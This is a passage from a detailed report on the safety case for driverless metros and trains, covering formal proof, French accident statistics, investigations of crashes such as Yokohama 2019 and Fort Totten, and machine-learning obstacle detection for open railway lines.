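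Lecomte and colleagues also report that a typical train-protection program generates 23,000 statements to prove. A computer proves 83% of them on its own, and engineers have to guide it through the remaining 3,900 or so. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, reports that engineers on other large B projects had to guide only 3.3% to 8.1% of the proofs and left none unfinished.

This record is impressive, but it comes largely from people who sell or use the method. Lecomte and his colleagues work for ClearSy, the company behind the main B tool. The years in service are also weaker evidence than they seem. If Line 14 had run 50 trains for nine years, a generous assumption for a line its size, the absence of failures would support a failure rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is only enough for SIL 2.

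Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proof provides evidence that a program has no mistakes at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is free of mistakes, the chance of it ever failing because of one is at most 1%, however many trains use it. But it is hard to know whether 99% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

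Their 1993 paper was more pessimistic. It said that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems. Train protection on a closed line now seems a good candidate, because the job is narrow and engineers have studied it for decades.

### What lay outside the proof

A proof shows that software matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. The specifications of Octys, for example, left out a condition on signalling delays that was necessary for safety, so software could have matched them and still been unsafe.

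Engineers now also look for such gaps by using a method related to B to check the reasoning about a whole system, including its equipment and operating procedures. Lecomte and colleagues report that putting everything into a single model was too laborious. Engineers now write many separate models of one or two pages each, which non-specialists can read. They used this approach on New York's line 7 and now use it on the new automatic lines in Paris.

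The track map also had to be checked separately. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, describes the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where Siemens had proved the control software correct on certain assumptions about the track layout. If the stored map broke one of them, the proof would no longer apply to that railway. The usual B tool ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions, so the team used a different one, ProB. According to Lecomte and colleagues, staff in the early 2000s checked such data by hand, comparing 100,000 items with 1,000 rules while the items kept changing, which usually took over six months. A computer can do the check in minutes once engineers have written the rules in mathematical form.

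Engineers also have to show that the hardware is safe. Lecomte and colleagues stress that software can't reach SIL 4 by itself, even when it is developed with B, because a faulty processor can make a correct program behave incorrectly. Railways use fail-safe computers to protect against this. The proof also doesn't cover code for functions that are not critical to safety. A typical train-protection project includes about 110,000 hand-written lines of such code, and engineers have to show that it can't interfere with the safety-critical code.

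The safety case also needs evidence about worn brakes, a child's foot in the platform gap and a passenger who pulls an emergency handle in a tunnel, because the software proof covers none of these.

### The argument in five premises

The safety case for an unattended metro can be reduced to five premises:

1. Engineers can list the hazards.
2. Each hazard has a safeguard with a known failure rate, unless the risk is tolerable without one.
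3. The safeguards fail sufficiently independently of one another.
4. The environment stays as the system definition describes it.
5. The train has a safe state that it can reach after a failure.

If all five hold, engineers can estimate the accident rate by adding up the hazards:

accident rate ≈ h₁q₁ + h₂q₂ + … + hₙqₙ

Here h is how often a hazard arises, and q is the chance that its safeguards fail when it arises. If engineers miss a hazard, the sum lacks its term. If two safeguards protect against the same hazard, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities only if the failures are independent. A change in the environment may change every h. The safe state keeps many values of q low because stopping the train works against many faults.

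A closed environment supports most of these premises, in different ways.

| Premise | Segregated track | Fixed routes | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards can be listed | Rules out cars, cyclists and other railways' trains | Engineers can examine every place a train can go | Most people on the track are there by arrangement |
| Known failure rates | Fewer obstacles for detectors to recognise | Engineers can calculate stopping distances in advance | Staff can inspect equipment on a schedule |
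| Independent failures | Little support | Little support | Harder for a vandal to damage several safeguards |
| Stable environment | Changes next door rarely affect the track | The route changes only when the railway changes it | Entries are authorised and recorded |
| Safe state | No outside traffic can run into a stopped train | Every possible stopping place is known | Rescuers can reach the train by planned routes |

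Segregation helps most with the list of hazards and with keeping the environment stable. Fixed routes make the calculations possible, and controlled access keeps the real railway close to the one described on paper. These features do little to keep the safeguards independent of one another. Even on a fully enclosed line, a power cut, a wrong map or a mistake in a shared program can disable several safeguards at once, so independence has to come mainly from the design of the equipment.

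### When a hazard is missing from the list

IEC 62267 describes its list of hazardous situations as a minimum. According to its introduction, the list does not necessarily cover every hazard that has arisen on existing driverless lines, and each new design or setting can create more. An authority that checks its line only against the standard therefore has good reason to doubt that it has found every hazard.

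Engineers' lists of hazards are only approximately complete. Lyon's first Line B doors, for example, met the European standard but still missed some cases in dragging trials. The lists become more complete as more lines open and operators share what went wrong, so they are more reliable for a conventional metro in a familiar setting than for an unusual one.

The safe state, in which trains stop, protects against some hazards that are missing from the hazard list. If a burst water main floods a cable duct and cuts the radio link, the trains stop even if nobody had thought of that hazard. An unlisted hazard is more dangerous when the system can't detect a fault, as when a passenger's coat is caught in a door that appears shut, or when stopping increases the danger, as it can in a burning tunnel.

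The environment can also change after the line opens. When an operator extends or modifies an existing driverless line, IEC 62267 applies only if the regulator considers the change significant. Regulators need this discretion because reassessing a whole metro for every new ticket gate would be excessive, but several small changes could together make the original description of the environment wrong without any of them triggering a full review. When a conventional line is converted to driverless running, the standard covers the new equipment and possibly the transition, but not the risks of the existing system.

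### When a failure is deliberate

Cybersecurity is a more serious gap. IEC 62267 does not specifically address security, though some of its safety requirements may help with it. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that the usual railway safety argument is a poor fit for attacks because it assumes failures are random, independent and statistically predictable. An attacker can choose when to act, make false data look plausible and cause several failures together.

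Deliberate attacks undermine calculations of failure rates. If two safeguards each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail by coincidence is one in 10 billion. But if one maintenance password gives access to both, the chance that both fail is roughly the chance that somebody steals and uses it. No one can calculate that chance from the reliability of the components, and it may change suddenly when someone publishes a new method of attack.

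A closed track also offers less protection against remote attacks, because a fence keeps a vandal away from the points but does not block radio signals or a supplier's remote connection. In 2008 someone in the Polish city of Łódź reportedly used a modified remote control to move tram points and derailed a tram. In 2023 attackers stopped trains in Poland by transmitting a radio command that required no authentication.

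The trains in the 2023 attack reached a safe state by stopping, which was what the attackers wanted. On a driverless metro, a similar attack could strand thousands of people in tunnels and lead to the mass evacuations that French operators already struggle with. Still, stopping is much better than a false movement authority, and publicly known attacks on railways' core safety systems are comparatively rare. The review warns that public reporting is incomplete, so that rarity is only modestly reassuring.

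European railways have a separate cybersecurity specification, CLC/TS 50701, which adapts an industrial standard, IEC 62443. Engineers divide the system into zones and allow data to pass between them only through monitored connections. IEC 62443 also has four security levels, which resemble SILs but describe how capable an attacker the system should resist rather than how often it may fail.

Security and safety can also conflict after the line opens. When a supplier discovers a security flaw, the operator wants to install the fix quickly, but changing the software may invalidate part of the safety case. If the operator waits for a new assessment, the trains keep running with a known weakness. The review recommends a single case that covers accidents, attacks and later changes together. Designers can also reduce these conflicts by putting the security functions in separate equipment at the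 edge of the network, which staff can update without changing the train-protection software.

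## What does the safety record of driverless metros show?

There appears to be no independent worldwide accident rate for unattended metros, although the industry does track the length of its lines. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* repeats UITP and Roland Berger's count of 1,686 km for 2023 and adds that 56% of the lines are heavy metros. But length is a poor measure of exposure, because a line with a train every two minutes has many more chances for an accident than one with a train every ten minutes. Calculating a worldwide rate would require train-kilometres or passenger trips from every operator, and accidents recorded under a common definition.

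Operators' own statements can't settle how safe driverless metros are. UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) draws on the experience of metros in the association's observatory, so the operators are in effect assessing themselves. Honolulu's claim that automation has caused no crash or injury on its line has the same weakness, because it depends on the operator's judgement about which injuries automation caused. Hawaii Public Radio's *Some U.S. transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* repeats the claim but doesn't say how far the trains have run.

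### Totals from France

France has much better data. STRMTG has monitored safety events on the country's metros and the RER regional lines since 2006. Operators report the events, and STRMTG checks the data with them. Fasquel (2025), in *Rapport annuel 2024*, gives a percentage breakdown of the country's metro traffic. The last two rows of the table apply those percentages to the national totals and leave out the RER, which has drivers throughout.

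| French metros in 2024 | Driverless (GoA4) | With drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 14 | 17 |
| Share of network length | 46% | 54% |
| Share of train-kilometres | 53% | 47% |
| Share of passenger trips | 43% | 57% |
| Train-kilometres | About 49 million | About 44 million |
| Passenger trips | About 900 million | About 1.2 billion |

Since 2006, no collision, derailment or other accident involving a group of passengers has caused a serious injury on these networks' driverless or crewed lines. Six collisions between trains from 2015 to 2024 hurt no one, and derailments in 2018 injured 15 people, none seriously. French driverless and crewed lines therefore have the same record of no serious injuries from the dangers that automatic train protection (ATP) exists to prevent.

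That record is good, but it is too short to confirm the failure rates in a safety case. If driverless trains had covered 49 million km in each of the past ten years, which is more than they did, they would have run for 14 million hours at an average of 35 km/h. By the 3/T rule, ten years without a serious accident would show only that the rate of serious accidents is probably below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. In the previous section's invented example, each safety function had to fail about 40 times less often than that.

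Nearly all the harm comes from accidents to individuals. Of the 582 people hurt or killed in 2024, 403 had fallen inside a train or while getting on or off. Between 2016 and 2024, STRMTG counted 32 deaths in almost 21 billion trips on metros and the RER, or about one death per 650 million trips. There were seven deaths in 2021, none in 2022 and eight in 2023, so one year's count is weak evidence of whether safety is improving.

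The official count of deaths excludes suicides, homicides and sudden illness, and it treats trespass separately. STRMTG's *Rapport annuel 2022 sur le parc, le trafic et les événements d'exploitation* (2023) records that two people died in 2022 while riding on the outside of trains and five died after entering the tracks, but the official number of deaths for that year was zero.

At least three of the four deaths counted in 2024 happened on Paris lines with drivers. This is weak evidence that automation is safer, because crewed lines carried about 65% of all metro and RER trips. If the risk per trip had been the same on every line, all four deaths would have fallen on crewed lines about 18% of the time by chance.

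### Why crewed lines are a poor comparison

STRMTG warns against ranking networks by safety, because their trains, platforms and equipment differ too much for a meaningful comparison. The biggest difficulty is that automation and platform doors usually come together. Paris Lines 1, 4 and 14 have both, as do all the lines in Lille, Rennes and Toulouse, while most crewed lines have neither. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need several lines with drivers and doors, and several with neither drivers nor doors. In France, only Paris Line 13, which has doors at some stations, fits the first group, and only Lyon's Lines B and D fit the second.

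Fall rates also vary with the type of train. Passengers fall more often on rubber-tyred metros than on steel-wheeled ones because rubber tyres allow harder braking. Most French driverless lines use rubber tyres. Among rubber-tyred lines, those with drivers have a higher rate of falls than driverless ones. Among driverless lines, the small VAL trains have a much lower rate than the larger conventional ones. An analyst could make driverless trains look better or worse by choosing which of these groups to compare.

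Driverless lines are also often newer, which can raise their accident rates at first. In 2022, platform-edge accidents became more frequent on French GoA4 lines, and STRMTG suggested that passengers needed time to get used to newly opened lines. New control systems also brake sharply more often while engineers are still removing faults, which throws passengers off balance. Later, when the equipment is reliable but not yet old, the same line may have fewer accidents than a much older one with drivers. Comparing the lines in either period therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver.

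Changes and gaps in reporting add further uncertainty. STRMTG tightened its definitions in 2019 and 2021, and operators have used its present database only since 2023. Operators often lose track of injured passengers who leave in an ambulance, so they may not learn of a later death. The published breakdown by grade is also inconsistent between editions. The 2022 edition plots platform-edge events on a scale up to 20 per million trips, while the 2024 edition plots the same measure for some of the same years on a scale up to 1.2. The method has evidently changed, so figures from the two editions can't be combined.

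Drivers also make mistakes that can't happen on an unattended line, though such a line may have faults of its own. In October 2024, a woman's coat and skirt caught in the doors of a train on Paris's Line 11, which has drivers. The driver skipped the required check and set off, even though the woman was trying to raise the alarm in view of the cab. Passengers stopped the train with the emergency handles. Drag detection like Lyon's might have stopped it sooner, but Lyon's system has also missed a case, and one accident on each type of line is too little evidence to show which protection is better.

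### Falls, trespass and suicides at the platform edge

The safety evidence is stronger for platform doors than for automation, especially on trespass. In 2024, French operators recorded 4,280 intrusions onto tracks without platform doors and 79 onto tracks with them. Fasquel's traffic figures imply that lines fully equipped with doors carried at least a quarter of all trips, so the intrusion rate per trip was at least 18 times as high without doors.

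The 79 intrusions are up from the 24 that STRMTG recorded for 2019, when ten lines had platform doors instead of thirteen. The additional lines explain some of the increase, and better reporting may explain some of the rest. Automatic systems still don't detect people who reach the track by climbing over the platform doors or forcing the doors between carriages.

Accidental falls have also become less common. Passengers made almost exactly the same number of trips in 2019 and 2024, so the counts are easy to compare.

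| Accidents on French metros and the RER | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from the platform onto the track | 129 | 92 | −29% |
| Falls between the train and the platform | 332 | 140 | −58% |

Fasquel attributes part of the improvement in the second row to new platform doors. Operators also ran safety campaigns over the same period, and the changes in reporting may have affected the count. The doors can still strike or trap people as they close. On lines with platform doors, the rate of such incidents rose over the three years to 2024, though few are serious.

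The French figures are only weak evidence that protection at the platform edge reduces suicides. In 2024 there were 21 suicides on French metros and the RER, 19 of them in the Paris region. Fasquel notes that four of the five networks elsewhere have some protection at the platform edge, and suggests this as one reason for their much lower numbers. But those five networks also carry much less traffic, and only three of them have platform doors. All five together had about 23% of the trips and, if we include attempted suicides, about 18% of the cases. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce that difference.

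Full-height platform doors must make it harder to reach the track, so they probably prevent suicides at the stations that have them. These figures can't show how many suicides the doors prevent, or how many people go to another station instead. A better study would compare the same stations before and after the doors were installed, along with similar stations that never had them.

### Yokohama: the train that ran the wrong way

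Accident reports explain failures that annual totals do not show. One of the most detailed, the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), covers an accident on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, a 10.8 km line whose small rubber-tyred trains had run unattended since 1994.

On 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers was waiting at the Shin-Sugita terminus. At 20:14:40 the station's equipment sent it a command to set its direction to outbound, away from the end of the track. A second later the train sent back confirmation that it had done so. At 20:14:57 it set off toward the end of the track instead, ran 24.5 m in about eight seconds and hit the buffer at 25 km/h.

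The buffer could stop a train moving at up to 10 km/h if the train was also braking, but this one was still accelerating. The emergency brake came on only after the impact, when the shock briefly opened a door in the third car. The crash injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously, which in Japanese accident reports means more than 30 days of treatment.

The physical cause was a broken wire. Each train had one wire, F, that carried the command to the motors to drive outbound, and another, R, that carried the command to drive inbound. Inside the first car, a bundle containing the F wire rested on the sharp edge of a steel rail. Vibration wore through the insulation over six years and 522,000 km. On an outbound trip within the hour before the accident, the wire touched the steel, shorted and broke.

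Nobody noticed, because the motor controllers stored the last direction they had received. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) describes how the controllers responded to the two wires.

| F wire (outbound) | R wire (inbound) | Response of the motor controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
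| Live | Live | Stop the train |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the last direction |

When the F wire broke, the train kept going outbound because its controllers kept the last direction they had received. It then returned inbound normally because the R wire still worked. At Shin-Sugita, the system switched off the R wire and tried to switch on the F wire. With neither wire live, the controllers again kept the last direction, which was inbound, towards the buffer.

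#### Why nothing stopped it

Three checks might have caught the error, but each failed for a different reason. The station's equipment compared the direction it had ordered with the direction the train reported. But the train's report came from a different pair of wires, which only selected which end of the train was in control. The original design would have reported the state of the F and R wires. The operator and the vehicle maker changed this during the design reviews because the train sometimes had to inch backwards after overshooting a platform. When it did, the F and R wires would reverse and appear to contradict the station's order.

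The train also had a detector for backward running. It was meant for a train rolling back slowly as it started on a slope, and it needed a signal from the F or R wire to determine which direction was backward. The failure it should have detected left both wires dead, which disabled the detector because it had nothing to compare the train's movement with.

Finally, the protection system limited the train's speed according to its position, which it read through an antenna in what should have been the leading car. The train was moving the other way, so the antenna was at the back, still in a section with a limit of 40 km/h. When the train hit the buffer, the antenna was 86 mm short of the section that protects the end of the track.

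A smaller circuit breaker would probably have prevented the crash. The short circuit drew about 65 amps for about a quarter of a second, too briefly to trip the 15-amp breaker, which also supplied the motor controllers. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, a separate 5-amp breaker for the direction wires would very likely have tripped. The emergency brake would then have come on, and the train could not have run.

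#### The assumption behind the design

A fail-safe circuit stops the train when it loses power, but this train kept its previous direction setting when both direction wires lost power. The memory function responsible came from ordinary trains with drivers, where it was meant to keep track of the wheels' direction during electric braking. It was harmless on those trains because the command to apply power could reach the motors only if a direction command was also present.

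Yokohama's older driverless trains sent power and direction commands along separate wires. This was safe because their motor controllers had no memory, so a train didn't move if its direction wire broke. The new trains combined this wiring with the motor controllers of crewed trains. The combination was dangerous, although each part had a good record.

Nobody involved in the project examined this combination, although the operator and the vehicle maker held 32 design-review meetings and there were 31 more with the equipment suppliers. Under their specification, the controllers would remember the direction when both wires were dead, but the specification did not cover what should happen if a command to apply power arrived in that state. The operator thought the vehicle maker was responsible for making the parts work together. The maker, which had never designed a vehicle of this type, said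 it couldn't understand all the functions of the automatic driving system and that suppliers had withheld some details as trade secrets.

The six other unattended Japanese systems that the investigators looked at had avoided the problem. Their train and trackside equipment compared several sources of direction information and kept the train still if the sources did not match. After the accident, the transport ministry brought the operators together in a council, which decided to change the motor controllers' software. The Japan Transport Safety Board also recommended that the ministry make companies exchange accurate information and settle who integrates the whole design.

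A driver would probably have prevented this accident. The train accelerated at about 0.9 m/s², so after four seconds it had moved about 7 m. If a driver had noticed and the brakes had begun to slow the train at that point, at a typical 1.0 m/s², it would have stopped after a total of about 13 m, well short of the buffer. The Japan Transport Safety Board says that crews on ordinary trains are expected to catch such abnormal movements, and that an unattended system has to detect them itself. Designers have to identify unwritten duties like this one before they remove the driver.

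### Other accidents on driverless lines

Osaka's New Tram, another line of small rubber-tyred trains, had a similar crash in October 1993, when a train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffer, injuring more than 200 people. The usual explanation is that a faulty relay kept the braking command from reaching the brakes. The operator put staff back on the trains for a time. Like the Yokohama accident, the crash happened at the end of a line, where a second system has only a short distance in which to stop a train.

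The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur normally runs without drivers and is designed to prevent collisions automatically. On 24 May 2021, an empty train under manual control after a fault collided head-on in a tunnel with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers, and more than 200 people were injured. The Malaysian government blamed the driver of the empty train for setting off in the wrong direction. The usual automatic protection was missing at the time, so safety depended on the driver getting the direction right.

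On the night of 7 October 2021, an earthquake derailed an unattended train on Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner. The train was running at about 49 km/h on a viaduct when the shaking began. Ishida and Ogawa (2024) report in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* that a dispatcher, alerted by the shaking and an early-warning alarm, pressed the button to stop every train. The Liner train stopped at a set of points with its front wheels off the concrete track. Eight of its 29 passengers were injured.

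The train derailed despite its rubber tyres and the line's side walls, partly because of the viaduct's unusual shape. The viaduct carried three tracks on a wide deck with tall supports, so it rocked from side to side as well as swaying. Investigators estimated that the vertical shaking under the train, near the edge of the deck, was about nine times as strong as at the centre. The rocking lifted the train's guide wheels until they climbed over their rail.

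The system had cut the power automatically. About ten minutes later, the dispatcher had it switched back on to drive the train to the next station by remote control and let the passengers out. Nobody had checked whether the train was still on its track. Sparks flew from the damaged power connection and smoke entered the cars. The dispatcher learned of this when a passenger used the emergency phone to report the sparks, the smoke and someone bleeding from the head.

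The decision made sense if the train was intact, since moving it would have been the quickest way to help. Staff on board would have felt the derailment or seen the wheels. The Japan Transport Safety Board recommended that staff inspect trains and track after a strong earthquake before restoring power, and that the operator protect this part of the viaduct against further derailments. Ishida and Ogawa add that the early-warning system should stop the trains automatically and that cameras in the cars would help controllers.

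Much less is certain about the death of a passenger on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 in January 2022. According to the OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022), a platform screen door trapped a woman and a train then struck her. The entry is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. It gives the cause as "a malfunction or operational error" without a sequence of events, which is too little evidence for the AI system failure claimed in its title. The gap between a platform screen and a train is a known danger, but the entry doesn't establish whether a sensor, a door control or a member of staff failed.

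Some serious failures injure nobody and so hardly appear in casualty figures. The new driverless Line B in Rennes closed for over a month after a safety incident in November 2023. It reopened in December, but closed again after a second incident involving the guidance system on 3 January 2024. The operator and the authorities kept it closed until 20 June, more than five months, to deal with a fault that had hurt no one. Regulators ought to treat warnings this way, but a comparison based only on injuries would not reflect that caution.

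### Fort Totten was a different kind of accident

The collision at Fort Totten in Washington killed nine people in June 2009, more than any of the accidents above. The moving train had an operator in the cab, although the collision is often cited as a case against driverless trains. The train was driving itself when it hit a stopped train. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the signalling treated the occupied track as clear. The operator applied the emergency brake too late and was among the dead.

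Hawaii Public Radio reports that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the fault had nothing to do with the system that drives the trains. He is right that the driving software followed the limits it received. A human driver relying on the same signals would have received the same wrong information and could have corrected it only by looking at the track ahead.

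WMATA nonetheless switched off automatic driving for 15 years, and Clarke says the crash "paralyzed" its plans to automate further. Manual driving may have kept operators more alert, but it did not repair the track circuits. An unattended line that relied on the same faulty detection would have had the same collision. Fort Totten is therefore useful evidence about train detection on driverless metros, but not about the effect of removing the driver, since the train had one.

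David King, who studies urban planning at Arizona State University, told the Associated Press that automated transit needs a perfect record to keep the public's trust. By contrast, he said, SpaceX has been able to blow up rockets without losing support. If he is right, a rare accident that has little to do with automation can still delay it for years, as happened in Washington.

### What failed in each case

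The accidents fall into a few groups according to what went wrong.

| Accident | Kind of failure | What happened | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 1993 | Component | The brakes apparently never received the command to stop | More than 200 injured |
| Yokohama, 2019 | Component and specification | A wire broke, and the motors kept their last direction | 17 injured |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Change to manual working | A driver set off the wrong way | More than 200 injured |
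| Tokyo, 2021 | Boundary of the environment, then recovery by remote control | An earthquake derailed a train, and staff restored power before checking it | 8 injured |
| Shanghai, 2022 | Boundary of the environment, at the platform edge | A passenger was caught between the screen door and the train | 1 dead |
| Washington, 2009 (operator on board) | Component and maintenance | Track circuits failed to detect a stopped train | 9 dead |

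In the cases with a known cause, the problems arose where the automatic system interacted with something else, such as a worn wire, an older design, a viaduct in an earthquake or a person taking over. The driving software did not misjudge a route or choose a bad speed for the conditions. This fits the five premises of the safety case. The Yokohama incident contradicted the premise that safeguards fail independently, because one dead wire both reversed the train and disabled the detector. It also showed that a list of hazards can be incomplete even after more than 60 meetings. In Tokyo, the environment changed within seconds, and the safe state lasted only until someone restored the power.

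People were involved in all of these incidents. They routed the wire in Yokohama, maintained the track circuits in Washington, drove the empty train in Kuala Lumpur and restored the power in Tokyo. Removing the driver eliminates one source of human error but leaves the others, and some of these become more important because nobody on the train can correct them.

Fasquel reports that staff in France have had to take manual control of driverless trains markedly more often since 2020, and suggests that ageing equipment and early problems with new systems are responsible. Each takeover depends on skills that staff seldom use. A line with very reliable ATP could therefore still become more dangerous if its trains left automatic operation more often.

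These five accidents, spread over almost 30 years, are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, and they are not a random sample. Three happened in Japan, whose investigators publish unusually thorough reports, so a similar accident elsewhere might have attracted less attention. Two of the Japanese cases are well documented because a whole train was involved, while a passenger dragged by a door may appear only as an entry in an annual table.

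The small number of deaths also cannot show that driverless metros are safer than crewed ones. The nine deaths at Fort Totten equal more than a quarter of all the deaths STRMTG counted in France over nine years, so one collision on that scale could reverse a comparison that had favoured driverless lines for a decade.

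## Can vehicles run without drivers where the way is open to others?

Ordinary railways run through forests, fields and towns, and many roads cross them at ground level. Cars, cattle, trespassers and fallen trees can end up on the track. Passenger trains often share the track with freight trains and maintenance vehicles that have different brakes and signalling equipment. Fog, snow and low sun limit what a driver or a camera can see. The IEC's safety standard for unattended metros does not apply to these railways by default.

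Some open lines also rely more on procedures to keep trains apart. On the Mount Isa line in Queensland, controllers authorise one train movement at a time in each section. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report* (2026) describes a freight train that stopped over 300 m short of the sign it should have reached. Its rear wagons were still blocking the track when another freight train hit them.

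A driver is the last protection against many of these hazards, but often can't prevent a collision. In September 2024, a truck pulling three trailers failed to stop at a level crossing south of Alice Springs and collided with The Ghan, a passenger train. According to the ATSB's *Truck did not stop at level crossing before The Ghan collision* (2026), the truck driver was seriously injured, and the 260 people on the train were unhurt.

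### Trains that can't stop within sight

On the open line, a train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects measurements of how far away drivers notice things on the track. The last column of the table assumes a two-second reaction and braking at 1.0 m/s², a good rate for a train.

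| What is on the track | Typical distance at which the driver sees it | Highest speed from which the train could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 95 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 81 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 72 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | Under 60 m | Under 33 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 22 km/h |

The first four rows come from German field experiments and the last two from Japanese accident records. The accident records probably make drivers look worse than they are, because when a driver sees a tree in time, there may be no accident to record.

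With the same brakes, a train at 160 km/h needs about 1,080 m to stop. If its driver first sees a person 240 m ahead, the train will still be doing about 147 km/h when it reaches them. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in one European region from 2022 to 2024, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) of collisions with obstacles in good visibility and 12% in all conditions.

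Watching the track is still worthwhile. Sounding the horn may make a trespasser move, and braking early reduces the force of a collision. The driver can also warn other trains and call for help.

Without a driver, an obstacle detector has to do this work, and the safety case has to account for its failures. In the accident formula for metros, fences and platform doors keep the frequency of obstacles, h, very low. On an open line h is much higher, so the chance that protection fails, q, has to be much lower to give the same accident rate. Better sensors can help only up to a point, since even a perfect detector couldn't stop a train in time if a car drove onto a crossing five seconds before the train arrived.

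### Why learned recognition fits badly with railway standards

A camera-based detector usually relies on machine learning. Engineers show a neural network many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Conventional safety software, such as that of Paris Line 14, starts from an exact specification that engineers can prove it meets, but nobody can write an equally exact specification of what a person looks like from a moving train at dusk.

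EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, was written for software built to a specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard accepts artificial intelligence at SIL 0, below the four safety integrity levels, for work such as predicting faults, but does not recommend it at any higher level. The paper explains that a learned component's behaviour depends mostly on data, while the standards concentrate on instructions. An assessor could check every line of a network's code and find nothing wrong, even if the network had never been trained on an image of someone in a wheelchair.

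Hunter and colleagues warn that good average results can hide rare situations in which a system consistently does badly. For example, if 1% of the people in a set of test images are lying down, a detector could miss all of them and still find 99% of the people in the set.

Railways also have few suitable images to train on. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* gives this and the lack of practical guidance on certifying machine learning as reasons why success on metros has not carried over to main lines. At 125 mph, a British driver should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 m away. In a small test, the researchers trained a standard image detector on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images, and showed it pictures taken 400 m from green signals. It produced no valid detections.

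This result is weak evidence of what a purpose-built system could do, because OSDaR23 concentrates on tracks and obstacles and many of its images have low resolution. Trains can also receive signal information by radio. The result still shows that a detector that works at the distances needed on a street may be useless at the distances needed on a main line.

The researchers propose narrowing the task by teaching a system one route at a time, as railways do with drivers. The system would use landmarks such as a platform edge to identify its situation and therefore what to pay attention to. In 25 simulated runs into Newcastle, this raised its accuracy in predicting the correct control input during cruising from 65–75% to about 80%, and to about 90% when it also used its previous inputs. But a railway professional had tuned the weights for that route, and the simulator always supplied the train's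 position. A real train would have to recognise each landmark reliably before using it.

### Building a reliable detector from unreliable ones

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, argue that cameras could already be safe enough for GoA4 freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They accept that a single image-recognition program is far too unreliable, so they combine six.

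The programs work in pairs, called modules. In each pair, one program uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The two have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. If either reports an obstacle, the module reports one. If their results keep differing, the module also reports a fault. Three modules feed a final voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track. Fog or snow could blind every camera at once, but the design assumes that at least one program in each pair will detect that its images are useless and report a fault, which stops the train.

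The calculation starts from a 4% chance that one program misses an obstacle. Published results suggested that neither type of program would have a miss rate below about 2%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs in a module miss the obstacle | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Obstacles or degraded images arise twice a day | 2 ÷ 24 | 0.083 per hour |
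| Dangerous failures | 0.083 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The paper uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. The resulting rate is almost 300 times lower. For a single module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, although its inputs lead to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final figure, and either rate is hundreds of times too high for one module to meet the limit.

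The margin depends on the six programs making their mistakes independently. If all six missed the same 1% of obstacles, perhaps grey objects in deep shadow, the failure rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, or 8,000 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the six could all miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and a small, dark object is likely to be hard for any camera to detect.

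Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for this. They would record which pixels each program relied on for its answer and check statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, engineers would retrain the network or change its structure. The test could expose programs that work in much the same way. But two programs can rely on different parts of an image and both be wrong, and a test on ordinary images may include too few of the rare images that matter.

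They also propose a way to search for kinds of obstacle that a network can't recognise. Engineers would sort the images that the network recognises into classes, then draw random test images until they had covered every class. From the number of draws, they could estimate how many more they would need to find a missing class of a given rarity. If one obstacle image in 100,000 belonged to such a class, about 300,000 random images would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The mathematics is sound, but the method requires a collection of images that represents what trains will meet, which railways don't have.

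The assessment covers only missed obstacles and gives no rate for false alarms. False alarms matter a lot in this design because any of the six programs can stop the train. If each gave a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would stop needlessly about every 17 hours.

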